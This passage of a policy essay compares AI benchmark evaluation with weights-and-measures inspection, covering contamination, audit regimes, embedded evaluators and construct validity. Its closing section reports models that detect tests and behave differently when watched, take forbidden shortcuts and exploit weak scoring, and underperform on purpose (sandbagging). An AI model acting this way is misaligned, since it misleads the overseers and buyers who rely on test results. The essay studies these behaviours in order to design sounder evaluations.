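Developers and buyers have to trust NIST's staff and the researchers who contributed the data, who may have kept copies. If NIST can reach a closed model only through the developer's servers, the questions will pass through those servers, where the developer could see them.

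Wohnig and colleagues object to leaving so much to one institution. When a single curator controls the questions, the scoring and who may take the test, outsiders can't tell whether a higher score reflects a better model or a favourable choice of questions. They instead propose PeerBench, which has a working prototype and is meant to supplement open benchmarks. A network of contributors writes and reviews the questions. All models take the test in the same sealed environment, which would also remove many of the differences between harnesses. Some questions are retired after each round, and once public they can't be used for new scores.

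Publishing the questions late could let a dishonest writer change them first. PeerBench therefore has writers publish a checksum of each question and answer in advance. They should add some random characters before computing it, because otherwise anyone could compute the checksums for A, B, C and D and see which one matches. Reviewers later see a random sample and check it against the published checksums. If a writer had altered 50 of 1,000 questions, a sample of 50 would include at least one altered question about 93% of the time.

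Retiring questions limits the damage from leaks but does not end it. Suppose the organisers replace the oldest fifth of the questions after each round, so each is used five times, and a question has a 5% chance of leaking each time it is used. In a typical round, about 10% of the questions will already have leaked. A model that had learned the answers to all of these, but could have answered only 60% of them unseen, would score nearly 4 points too high. Replacing half the questions each round would cut the error to about 1 point, but the organisers would have to write two and a half times as many new ones.

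### Comparing this year's score with last year's

If one model scored 70% on last year's questions and another scores 75% on this year's, the second model may be better or the new questions may be easier. Exam boards often solve this problem by putting some of the same questions, called anchors, in both years' exams. AI evaluators can also run the same frozen reference models on both sets of questions.

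Suppose a reference model scores 70% on the old set and 60% on the new one. The new questions are harder, but adding 10 points to every new score would be wrong, since a model that scored 95% would end up with 105%. The formula that gives each model an ability and each question a difficulty suggests converting odds instead. If all the questions within a set are about equally hard, the calculation is:

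- The reference model's odds of a correct answer are 70 to 30 on the old set, or 2.33, and 60 to 40 on the new one, or 1.5. The ratio between them is 1.56.
- A new model that scores 75% on the new set has odds of 75 to 25, or 3.
- Multiplying 3 by 1.56 gives 4.67, which corresponds to about 82% on the old set.

With 200 questions in each set, random variation in the reference model's answers alone could move that 82% by about 6 points either way. Using ten reference models of similar strength would reduce this to about 2 points if their errors were independent.

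A leak can distort the conversion without anyone noticing. If the reference model had memorised part of the old set, its 70% would be too high. The new questions would then look harder than they are, and every new model's converted score would be too high. An institute can prevent this by choosing reference models that were frozen before anyone wrote the questions. Leaked anchors inflate converted scores in the same way, and anchors are especially likely to leak because they stay in use longest. If one anchor suddenly becomes easy for a single developer's models while the others stay as hard as before, it has probably leaked.

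The conversion also assumes that both sets test the same thing. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) notes that simple versions of this method need careful checks that the answers depend on a single ability. If the new set contained more chemistry, for example, the same conversion would not suit both a model that is good at chemistry and one that is not.

Wohnig and colleagues also suggest discounting old scores as time passes. It would be better to date the scores and leave them unchanged, as laboratories do with the figures on calibration certificates, even though a certificate can go out of date.

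### How much should evaluators publish?

In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), Jake Taylor argues for much more openness. Taylor helped set up the US government's AI testing centre at NIST and now runs the company Axiomatic AI. Taylor wants the centre to publish a set of evaluations alongside the government's classified ones, and wants federal agencies to require evidence from the published set when they buy AI. Taylor answers the usual objection, that publishing a test shows an adversary what to evade, by pointing to cryptography, where the question was settled long ago. The algorithms that protect federal systems are public, and people trust them because outsiders could examine them.

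The comparison with ciphers is a good argument for publishing methods but a weaker one for publishing questions. A cipher with a public algorithm still relies on a secret key, which the algorithm doesn't reveal. In an AI test, the harness, the marking guide and the rules for writing questions are like the algorithm, and the questions are like the key. Replacing a key takes almost no effort, whereas an expert may need hours to write a good question. Where a computer can generate new questions and check the answers, as NIST's server does for cryptographic software, evaluators can publish the whole method and lose very little.

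*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* goes further and recommends that evaluators publish each question, the model's answer and its score. Evaluators routinely discard these records after calculating the total score. The paper's own archive, OpenEval, holds more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models to over 160,000 questions. Outsiders can use such records to look for bad questions and signs of contamination, which aren't visible in a total score. The auditors of Terminal-Bench could find its faulty tasks because they could read them, but the same faults in a hidden test might remain for years.

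The paper argues that contamination is manageable compared with the harm from decisions based on poorly checked claims. This is convincing for the widely used benchmarks in OpenEval, most of which were already public. But publishing a hidden test immediately would destroy the secrecy that made it useful.

Secrecy can also hide bias. Wohnig and colleagues imagine two models that each solve half of all tasks. A curator who keeps only the tasks that the first solves and the second fails creates a test on which the first scores 100% and the second zero. Some curators also have a motive to skew a test. ICLR Blogposts' *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* warns that a private curator's expert markers will tend to favour models trained on the same curator's data. An enclave would run a biased test correctly and keep the bias hidden, so the evaluator's independence matters more when the questions are secret.

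AILuminate is a compromise between the two positions. In each language, it has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones for the official test, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*. Outsiders can judge the quality of the public prompts, and comparing a model's results on the two sets can reveal whether its developer trained it on the public one. If the sets are equally difficult and a model gives unsafe answers to about 5% of prompts, chance will rarely produce a gap of more than 0.6 percentage points between its two results. A model that does 2 points better on the public set has almost certainly benefited from training on those prompts or very similar ones.

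Delayed publication, as in PeerBench, would suit most other tests, but evaluators may never be able to release questions that are dangerous in themselves, such as detailed ones about biological weapons. Vetted outside reviewers could still read those questions and publish their findings about quality.

The reasons for keeping test questions secret don't apply to the rules of a testing programme. In November 2026, however, the White House's cyber office refused to hand over key documents about the government's voluntary AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government had reached an agreement over the documents in September with the non-profit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued under the Freedom of Information Act. Some documents may contain sensitive details that officials could justifiably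 black out. But buyers can't judge how far to trust a passing result unless they can see who tests the models, what procedure the testers follow and how much error is allowed.

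## Who would inspect AI evaluations, how often and with what powers

A county inspector who finds a petrol pump giving short measure can take it out of use the same day. Under the model weights-and-measures law that NIST publishes for American states, inspectors may enter commercial premises during business hours, test the instruments there, order faulty ones out of use and seize them as evidence. They need the owner's consent or a warrant only for places closed to the public. Obstructing an inspector and selling less than the quantity claimed are both offences. Owners can't choose a more lenient inspector, because inspectors work for a public authority, which often recovers part of the cost of inspection through fees on every scale and pump.

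People who check AI evaluations have few of these powers. In the United States, the company being audited generally chooses the auditor and decides what the auditor may see, and it often pays the auditor.

### An accord that leaves the auditor undefined

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company monitors its own models, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls, and a committee of independent directors receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it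 creates no legal duties.

In December the White House published deadlines for AI companies, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and they may be hired a month before the standards they will check are in place.

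The accord also leaves open who may audit, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would profit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave this gap. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls and still call the review independent.

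Because the auditor's task is to assess controls, an audit may also miss errors in benchmark scores. An auditor could confirm that a company tests every model for dangerous knowledge without checking whether the scorer marks the answers correctly, much as a pub inspector could read the staff instructions on pouring beer without measuring a pint.

The federal government also has a voluntary arrangement for reviewing models. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), an order of 2 June encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days with a model before its release, down from 90 in earlier drafts. Thirty days would be long enough to run many tests, but the framework for these reviews is confidential, whereas any station owner can read the procedure for testing a fuel pump. On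 9 September a group of AI policy advocates asked the president to publish the framework, in the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

### What the law already allows

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be appropriately accurate. Providers must declare their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use, a little like the volume on a bottle's label. Article 15(2) requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, in cooperation with organisations such as "metrology and benchmarking authorities", but it doesn't create such an authority or let anyone inspect a benchmark. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 for most systems.

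The Act provides stronger powers over general-purpose models, the kind that most published benchmark scores describe. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and request access to the model and its source code. The Commission can restrict a model's sale or have the model recalled. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for reasons that include giving the Commission incorrect information. These enforcement powers apply from August 2026. They could cover a false score that a company submitted to the Commission, but probably not one that appeared only in its advertising.

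California's SB 53, passed in 2025, takes the approach summed up by the title of *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies can check what they say. The law doesn't require an outside audit, but it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a company's most advanced models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A false score on a test of bioweapons knowledge would probably break this rule, but a false score on school mathematics would not.

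California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The law's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so one violation would cost such a company less than 0.2% of its annual revenue. A penalty that small could turn into a fee, as the fines on medieval brewers did. Singer and colleagues note that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

Ordinary consumer law also covers false accuracy claims. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission accused Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, of advertising 98% accuracy when independent tests had found 53% on general content. But under the law it used, the Commission generally can't fine a company for a first deception. The case also depended on someone having measured the tool's actual accuracy.

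| | Weights-and-measures inspector | External auditor under the accord | The European Commission's AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | A state, county or local council | The company | The Commission |
| Who pays | The public, often with fixed fees from owners | Left open | The EU |
| Right of entry | Commercial premises in business hours | Whatever the company allows | Can demand documents and access to a general-purpose model |
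| Power to stop use | Can order an instrument out of use | None | The Commission can restrict or recall a model |
| Penalty for a false claim | Fines or prosecution | None | Fines for incorrect information given to the Commission |

The EU has most of an inspector's powers, including the power to enter premises. It lacks an equivalent of the prover, the reference device inspectors use to test a meter, and no law or standard specifies how much error an evaluation harness may have.

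### A desk inside the company

Some developers have offered evaluators far more access than the law requires. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from the non-profit METR access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Six METR employees have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), though Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

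An embedded evaluator would help when a developer runs an evaluation forty times and publishes only one result. The evaluator could see the other 39 results and ask the people who ran the evaluation why they discarded them.

The drawbacks are mostly social. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, says he has audited about 30 AI companies. He told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors who have a desk at the company and go to staff drinks find it hard to criticise people who have become almost their friends. Chiodo also objects to the company's right to redact. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable, but the law professor Lilian Edwards still expects redactions to be a political and commercial matter. Readers could judge this better if the evaluator published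 how many passages the company had removed and the reason for each.

Embedding also creates a technical problem. In August 2026 the non-profit laboratory Transluce reported that leading models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company, as an evaluator with a company account may. Weights-and-measures officials in California caught the altered fuel pumps by posing as customers, and AI evaluators should similarly run some of their tests from ordinary paid accounts.

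More than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations have signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which sets terms for evaluators working inside AI companies. Under these terms, an evaluator should have the same access as the company's own senior risk staff and keep editorial control. A company should embed several organisations and let them disagree in public. Any redaction should have a time limit and a narrow purpose. The company should not retaliate over an unflattering report, and the evaluator should have funding that would continue after one.

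These conditions grant more access than the rules for most inspectors do. But they let the company choose its evaluators, and they give nobody the power to stop a model or a false claim. The Forum describes embedding as a complement to other oversight.

The signatories want evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the company they evaluate, but this condition already looks hard to meet. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. The two companies had already announced a partnership to sell Claude to businesses in December 2025. Accenture may do careful work, but if its relationship with Anthropic broke down, it would lose other business as well as an audit fee.

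Anthropic acknowledges the weakness of funding its own evaluator and considers pooled or government funding a better arrangement, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Other funding exists. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026, but few evaluators could count on raising as much, and commitments can run out.

### What happened in Gujarat when the factories stopped paying

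The best evidence on whether it matters who pays an auditor comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013), which reports an experiment on air and water pollution audits in the state of Gujarat in western India. Each year, factories there with a high potential to pollute had to choose and pay a private auditor, who measured their emissions and sent the results to the state regulator.

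The economists worked with the regulator for two years, 2009 and 2010, on 473 factories. About half, chosen at random, stayed under the old system. For the rest, they changed several things together:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Other technical staff went back to a random 20% of the sites to repeat the auditor's readings.
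- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories were over the limit for particulates (soot and dust). The economists' own measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which suggests the auditors invented them. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts.

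Many auditors worked under both systems in the same year, and the same firms reported more truthfully under the new one, so they evidently already knew how to take accurate readings. This suggests that accreditation alone may not solve the problem, because a certificate of competence would not have changed these auditors' incentive to lie.

The trial has limits as a guide to AI. The economists introduced the first three changes as a package, so it is unclear whether random assignment, for example, would work without repeat readings. Gujarat also had a numerical legal limit and a regulator that could close a factory. Without these, factories might have ignored honest reports. Gujarat had hundreds of factories, whereas the accord has six signatories, so an auditor who offends one company offends a large part of the market, even if somebody else assigns the work.

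In one respect, though, AI evaluations suit the Gujarat method better than factories do, because a second auditor can re-mark exactly the same answers from the test log. Smoke disperses, so a second reading on another day may differ from the first even if both auditors were honest.

Repeat checks also make it possible to estimate how strongly auditors are deterred from filing false reports. Suppose an auditor's accreditation is worth $5 million in future fees, and a proven false report would end it. If officials repeat 20% of reports and always recognise a false one, each false report costs the auditor $1 million on average. If they repeat only 2%, the cost falls to $100,000, and a client could easily offer the auditor a consulting contract worth more than that in return for a false report. A clearinghouse that assigned auditors but seldom repeated their work would lack a cheap and powerful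 deterrent.

### Who could stand between the auditor and the client

The proposal closest to Gujarat's system is in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). In it, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, collect fees from developers and assign an auditor to each job. They prefer this to a government testing agency because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and less expert.

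The plan would remove the developer's choice of auditor, which none of the embedding arrangements does. Its main weakness is that the fees are opt-in, so a company that expected a bad result could stay out, much as a dishonest factory would have stayed out of the Gujarat trial had it been voluntary. Congress could make membership compulsory or, as a gentler measure, federal agencies could buy only models whose scores had gone through the clearinghouse. The clearinghouse would also need to forbid auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit, since random assignment affects only the audit fee, not other payments.

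The industry could also run its own inspection body. FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. Firms that deal with the public must join it and pay its fees, and it can examine, fine or expel them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and can overturn its decisions. A similar body for AI could hire specialists at market salaries and write new rules faster than a legislature. The accord's signatories have already agreed to meet regularly and set standards, which could be a start.

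But FINRA's authority depends on the law, which stops a broker it expels from trading with the public. An AI body without legal backing would resemble a trade association. FINRA also has thousands of member firms, and none provides most of its budget. In an AI body with six members, each might pay a sixth of the inspector's salary. Medieval towns had a similar problem with officers who sold food, and Parliament's compromise was to add two honest men from outside the trade. That would suit an AI body's board too, ideally with the outsiders in the majority.

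Desai prefers accredited private auditors who declare their business ties, use defined criteria and submit to independent quality reviews. Calibration laboratories already work roughly this way, and the market could grow quickly. An accreditor could also test auditors by giving each one a harness with, say, ten deliberate faults and counting how many the auditor finds. Such accreditation would show that an auditor can find faults, but the evidence from Gujarat suggests that whether the auditor reports them depends more on who assigns the work and who checks it.

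NIST is the natural candidate for public testing. Its voluntary programme already tests models on unpublished data, and it doesn't depend on any developer's fees. But it has no power to enter a company or withdraw a false score, and its priorities can change with the administration. It would be better suited to holding the reference models and repeating a sample of private auditors' work than to auditing every developer itself. Outside staff repeated auditors' readings in a similar way in the Gujarat design.

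Staffing constrains every version of the inspection scheme. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for each role in the development team. That may be true when auditing a whole company, but checking a scorer against stored answers takes far fewer people, which is a good reason to start with that check.

All these schemes could also fail if they are badly drafted. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important risks or protect companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems too narrow to have changed much. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Because employers had wide discretion to decide whether the law covered their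 software, the study couldn't determine how many of the others were breaking it. A law on AI scores would have the same flaw if developers could decide which of their published numbers counted as "benchmark results".

The Center's companion survey, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), adds that it is notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. Even an independent auditor with full access can therefore certify a poor test.

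### Yearly, quarterly or at every new version

Yearly inspection suits a fuel pump because its meter usually drifts slowly, and laboratories can adjust the interval for other instruments according to their past errors. An evaluation harness, however, may work well for months and then change completely in an afternoon because somebody edited it.

Suppose a company releases a new version of its harness every three weeks, or about 17 a year, and an inspector always visits on the day of a release. With yearly visits, the company uses a certified version for only three weeks out of 52, or 6% of the time. With quarterly visits, the figure is 23%. If each release has a 5% chance of introducing a serious fault, the chance of at least one in a year is 58%. A fault that nobody else notices will distort scores for an average of about six months before a yearly visit, or about six weeks before a quarterly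 one.

Desai describes a service that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) already jointly offer. It combines a conventional examination of a company's controls with AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents that includes retesting every quarter. Quarterly retesting is a clear improvement on an annual audit, and fixed dates are easy to put in a contract. But a company could prepare for a known date, and most of the versions in the example above would still be released and replaced between tests.

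The alternative is to verify every new version, as a repaired shop scale must be verified again. A company could edit its harness whenever it liked but could not publish an official score until the new version had passed. Verification would have to be fast. If officials took two weeks to review each version, a company that released one every three weeks would have an approved harness only a third of the time. Automatic tests would have to do the routine checks on each version, while officials inspected the testing arrangements. Officials would also compare checksums, since a company might otherwise describe a major change as a minor one or not report it at all.

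California's SB 53 already combines the three kinds of interval. A large developer must review its safety framework at least once a year and normally send the state a summary of risks from internal use of its models every three months. It must also publish a report whenever it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. This last duty is a version trigger, but it applies to the model rather than the software that tests it.

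Inspecting a harness only when its version number changes would miss problems that arise outside it. A hosting company may compress the model, the questions may leak, or an AI scorer may misjudge a new model's answers because of their style. Officials would therefore also need to make some unannounced checks, ideally just after a company announces a score. If a company publishes 20 scores a year and officials re-mark four of them at random, they have a 37% chance of picking at least one false score if two are false, and a 72% chance if five are. If only one is false, they would miss it four times out of five, so random checks are better at deterring repeated false reporting than at catching a single false score.

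However, more inspections don't automatically improve behaviour. In a second Gujarat experiment, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same economists helped the regulator double its inspections of some factories and assign the extra inspections at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The regulator's staff had been better at finding the extreme polluters, and the economists estimated that inspections guided by the staff's judgement cut pollution about three times as much as the same number of random ones. AI inspectors should likewise spend much of their time on suspicious cases, such as a score that customers can't reproduce or a model that does much better on public questions than on private ones. They should still choose some checks at random, so that a company can't avoid inspection by keeping its false scores plausible.

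## Where AI scores differ from weights and volumes

Even an inspector with full legal powers needs a standard to check a score against. A fuel pump inspector checks volume, which laboratories can trace to the metre and so to the speed of light. Nobody has defined a unit of "reasoning" or "safety", so a score for either cannot be traced to a standard in this way. This is the most obvious reason to doubt the comparison with weights and measures, though probably not the best one.

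### Octane, hardness and other numbers without a unit

Metrologists have long measured things that have no natural unit. One example is the octane number shown on petrol pumps, which describes how well a fuel resists knock. Knock happens when part of the mixture in a cylinder explodes by itself instead of burning smoothly from the spark. On the octane scale, pure isooctane, which resists knock well, counts as 100, and pure heptane, which knocks easily, counts as 0. A blend of 90% isooctane and 10% heptane by volume has an octane number of 90 by definition.

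To rate a petrol, a laboratory runs it in a standard single-cylinder engine at a fixed speed of 600 revolutions a minute. The operator raises the engine's compression until the fuel knocks at a standard intensity, then runs two reference blends, one that knocks a little more than the sample and one that knocks a little less. Suppose the knock meter reads 54 for the 90 blend, 46 for the 92 blend and 51 for the sample. The sample's octane number is

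90 + 2 × (54 − 51) / (54 − 46) = 90.75

Laboratories run the sample and the reference blends in the same engine in the same session, so many of that engine's peculiarities cancel out. They also check the engine beforehand with fuels of known octane number, a known-answer test, and regularly compare results on shared samples. When two competent laboratories rate the same ordinary petrol, their results should differ by more than about 0.7 octane numbers only one time in twenty.

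To measure Rockwell hardness on the scale for hard steel, a machine presses a diamond cone into the metal with a small force, increases the force to a set value, returns to the small force and measures how much deeper the cone now sits. The hardness is 100 minus one point for every 0.002 millimetres of extra depth, so 0.08 millimetres gives 100 − 40 = 60. The procedure is part of the definition because a different cone or force would give a different number. Workshops check their machines on steel blocks of known hardness.

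An AI score can have a definition of this kind. "72% on version 4.0 of this benchmark, with these tools, this time limit and this scorer" has a clear meaning even if nobody can say what a unit of reasoning is. Two frozen reference models could also serve the same purpose as the two reference blends. Suppose they score 60% and 80% on one laboratory's harness and a new model scores 75%, three-quarters of the way between them. A second laboratory, whose computers have less memory, might get 54% and 74% for the reference models and 69% for the new one, which is still three-quarters of the way between them.

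This works only if the harness affects all three models alike, and the MMLU results for LLaMA-65B and Falcon-40B showed that it may not. Octane tests have the same problem. Most petrols score eight to ten points lower in the motor test, which uses a faster engine and a hotter mixture, than in the research test, and some lose much more than others. Petrol therefore has two octane numbers, one from each test. Evaluators could likewise publish one score under tight resource limits and another under generous ones.

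The International Vocabulary of Metrology classes octane number and Rockwell hardness as ordinal quantities, which put things in order but have no unit. A rise from 30 to 32 on the Rockwell scale is not necessarily the same increase in hardness as a rise from 60 to 62. For the same reason, benchmark users should be careful with statements such as "twice the improvement of the previous model".

Calibration is possible without a unit, but laboratories can agree perfectly on a number that predicts nothing useful. In 1932, engineers compared laboratory octane ratings with how cars behaved when climbing a hill near Uniontown, Pennsylvania, and changed the laboratory conditions to match the road better. More comparisons between laboratories would not have revealed the mismatch, because they all followed the same procedure.

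A number that predicts well can also stop doing so. Engine researchers estimate how well a fuel will resist knock in a particular engine with the formula

research number − K × (research number − motor number)

where K depends on the engine. The American average amounts to setting K at 0.5, but in many modern turbocharged engines K is near zero or negative. Take one petrol with a research number of 95 and a motor number of 85, and another with 92 and 88. An American pump would label both 90. In an engine where K is −0.5, the first performs like a 100 and the second like a 94. The laboratories measured both fuels correctly, and the label still misleads this driver.

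An octane number measures only a fuel's resistance to knock. For decades, refiners raised it cheaply by adding a lead compound that poisoned people, and the tests correctly recorded the higher resistance.

### A correct score and a false claim

Octane ratings gained acceptance because someone tested them on the road. Developers of AI benchmarks often skip the equivalent step, according to *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), the largest review of the subject so far. The review examined the construct validity of 445 benchmarks, or how well each one measures what its developers say it does.

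The review started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189. An AI model, which the team had checked against human judgements on 50 papers, then reduced the list to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read those papers, kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

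| What the reviewers looked for | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| A comparison with human performance | 32.4% |
| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Many of the definitions would not satisfy a metrologist either. Of the papers that gave a definition, 47.8% defined a concept whose meaning experts dispute, such as "harmlessness". Therefore, only about 41% of all the papers had a definition that most people in the field would accept.

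These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently read a random 46 of the papers, and their average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that means giving the same answer about 76% of the time. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, which may be better or worse. A paper that offers no evidence of validity may still describe a good test. But the gaps are too large to be explained by disagreements between reviewers, and a buyer can't assume that a benchmark's name describes what it measures.

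A false claim can rest on a flawless score. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American school mathematics competition that does not allow calculators, so its question writers choose numbers that are easy to work with. Language models struggle more with larger numbers, and a benchmark built from AIME questions would hardly test that weakness.

Suppose a developer's model scores 92% on problems of this kind, the scorer makes no mistakes, and two national institutes reproduce the result. The developer then advertises the model as "92% accurate at financial calculations". If the model is right 92% of the time with small numbers but only 60% with large ones, and 70% of the customers' calculations involve large ones, the model will be right on about 70% of their calculations (0.3 × 92 + 0.7 × 60). An inspector who re-marked every test answer would confirm the 92%, and only a test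 on the kind of calculations the customers do would show that the advertised figure is wrong for them.

Some benchmarks combine several skills in one score. GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school mathematics problems, was introduced as a probe of reasoning. Solving a problem requires a model to understand the text, work out the steps and do the arithmetic, and a wrong answer doesn't show which of these went wrong. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K broadly valid as a test of school mathematics, but want more evidence before anyone treats it as a test of logical reasoning. They suggest letting the model answer with an expression such as 12 × 7 and having the scorer calculate the result, so that arithmetic slips don't count against the model's reasoning.

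Defenders of the metrology model can reply that weights-and-measures officials never promised validity. In countries that put blood-pressure monitors under legal control, officials check that the monitors read pressure correctly. Doctors followed thousands of patients for years to establish that high pressure predicts strokes, and they needed accurate monitors to do it. Researchers could likewise calibrate the harness first and then find out whether its scores predict success at real work.

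I find no fault with that division of labour in principle, but in AI the doctors' half is mostly missing.

Few benchmark authors have followed customers to see whether a higher score meant better work, and by the end of a two-year study, the developer would have long since replaced the model. Until such evidence exists, regulators could at least control the wording of certificates. A fuel pump shows how many gallons were sold but not how far the car will go on them. Similarly, a certificate for the invented model above could say "school competition problems with small numbers" and leave out "financial calculations".

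### When the model suspects a test

Petrol flows through a meter the same way whoever is buying it. The altered pumps in Los Angeles and Volkswagen's cars behaved differently under test only because somebody had programmed them to. Even without such programming, AI models now often generate text suggesting that they may be under test.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on its tests of unreleased models in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026). In 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

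A model can consider that it might be in a test without being able to tell tests from ordinary work. If the model also wondered about tests in 80% of its ordinary sessions, and half of all its sessions were tests, its suspicion would raise the probability that a given session was a test from 50% to only about 55%. Interpreting the 96% therefore requires a comparable figure from real use. The 96% also doesn't show whether the suspicion changed what the model did.

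Anthropic has published a measure that comes closer to this. An investigator uses tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge then rates from 1 to 10 how far the model treated the situation as a test. A rating of 6 or more means the model's suspicion that it was being tested was connected to a specific choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little indication of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

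A small experiment on a related model suggests the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice describes a programming task with a forbidden shortcut left in as bait. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts. When an extra line at the start of the prompt said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

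The same post shows how this could mislead a buyer. Across a set of baited tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 about 30%, which makes Fable look three times as honest. But peralice suspects that Fable exploits weak scoring about as often as Opus does, and Fable did exploit an accidental flaw in an ordinary Terminal-Bench task.

A model that suspects it is being tested does not always score better. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests with how they behaved when making similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose of the test and telling it an incorrect one moved the results substantially in opposite directions.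 The gaps between test and real use were largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose.

This seems to conflict with the Fable result, but the line in that experiment said the benchmark measured behaviour, so it revealed part of the test's purpose as well as its existence. Both results fit the idea that a model's guess about what the evaluator wants matters more than its knowledge that it is being tested. An inspector can't correct for this with a fixed adjustment, because the error can raise or lower the score.

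A model cannot gain knowledge of chemistry by detecting that it is being tested, so a good score on questions it has not seen before is fairly safe evidence of ability. A poor score is weaker evidence of inability, since developers can train models to underperform on purpose, a practice called sandbagging. Both high and low scores for honesty or caution are less reliable, because they are supposed to predict what a model does when nobody is testing it.

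Undercover purchases caught the pumps in California, and evaluators can also vary their tests and run them without notice. Suppose an agent takes forbidden shortcuts in 30% of tasks it believes are real and 5% of those it suspects are tests, and never suspects real work. If it recognises 90% of ordinary tests, the measured rate will be 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 30, or 7.5%. If more varied tests cut recognition to 50%, the measured rate rises to 17.5%, which is much closer to the 30% rate in real work but still more than a third below it.

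It is difficult to make models recognize tests even less often. A rigged pump can respond only to a few things, such as the volume and speed of the flow, so an inspector can vary all of them. A model reads the entire task, and an invented company with tidy files and an unusually tempting password may reveal that the task is a test. Evaluators don't have a list of such clues. Discarding the runs in which the model mentions a test would miss any in which it acts on a suspicion it never writes down. Some tests also have to be artificial, since evaluators can't give a model access to a real hospital to find out whether it would attack one.

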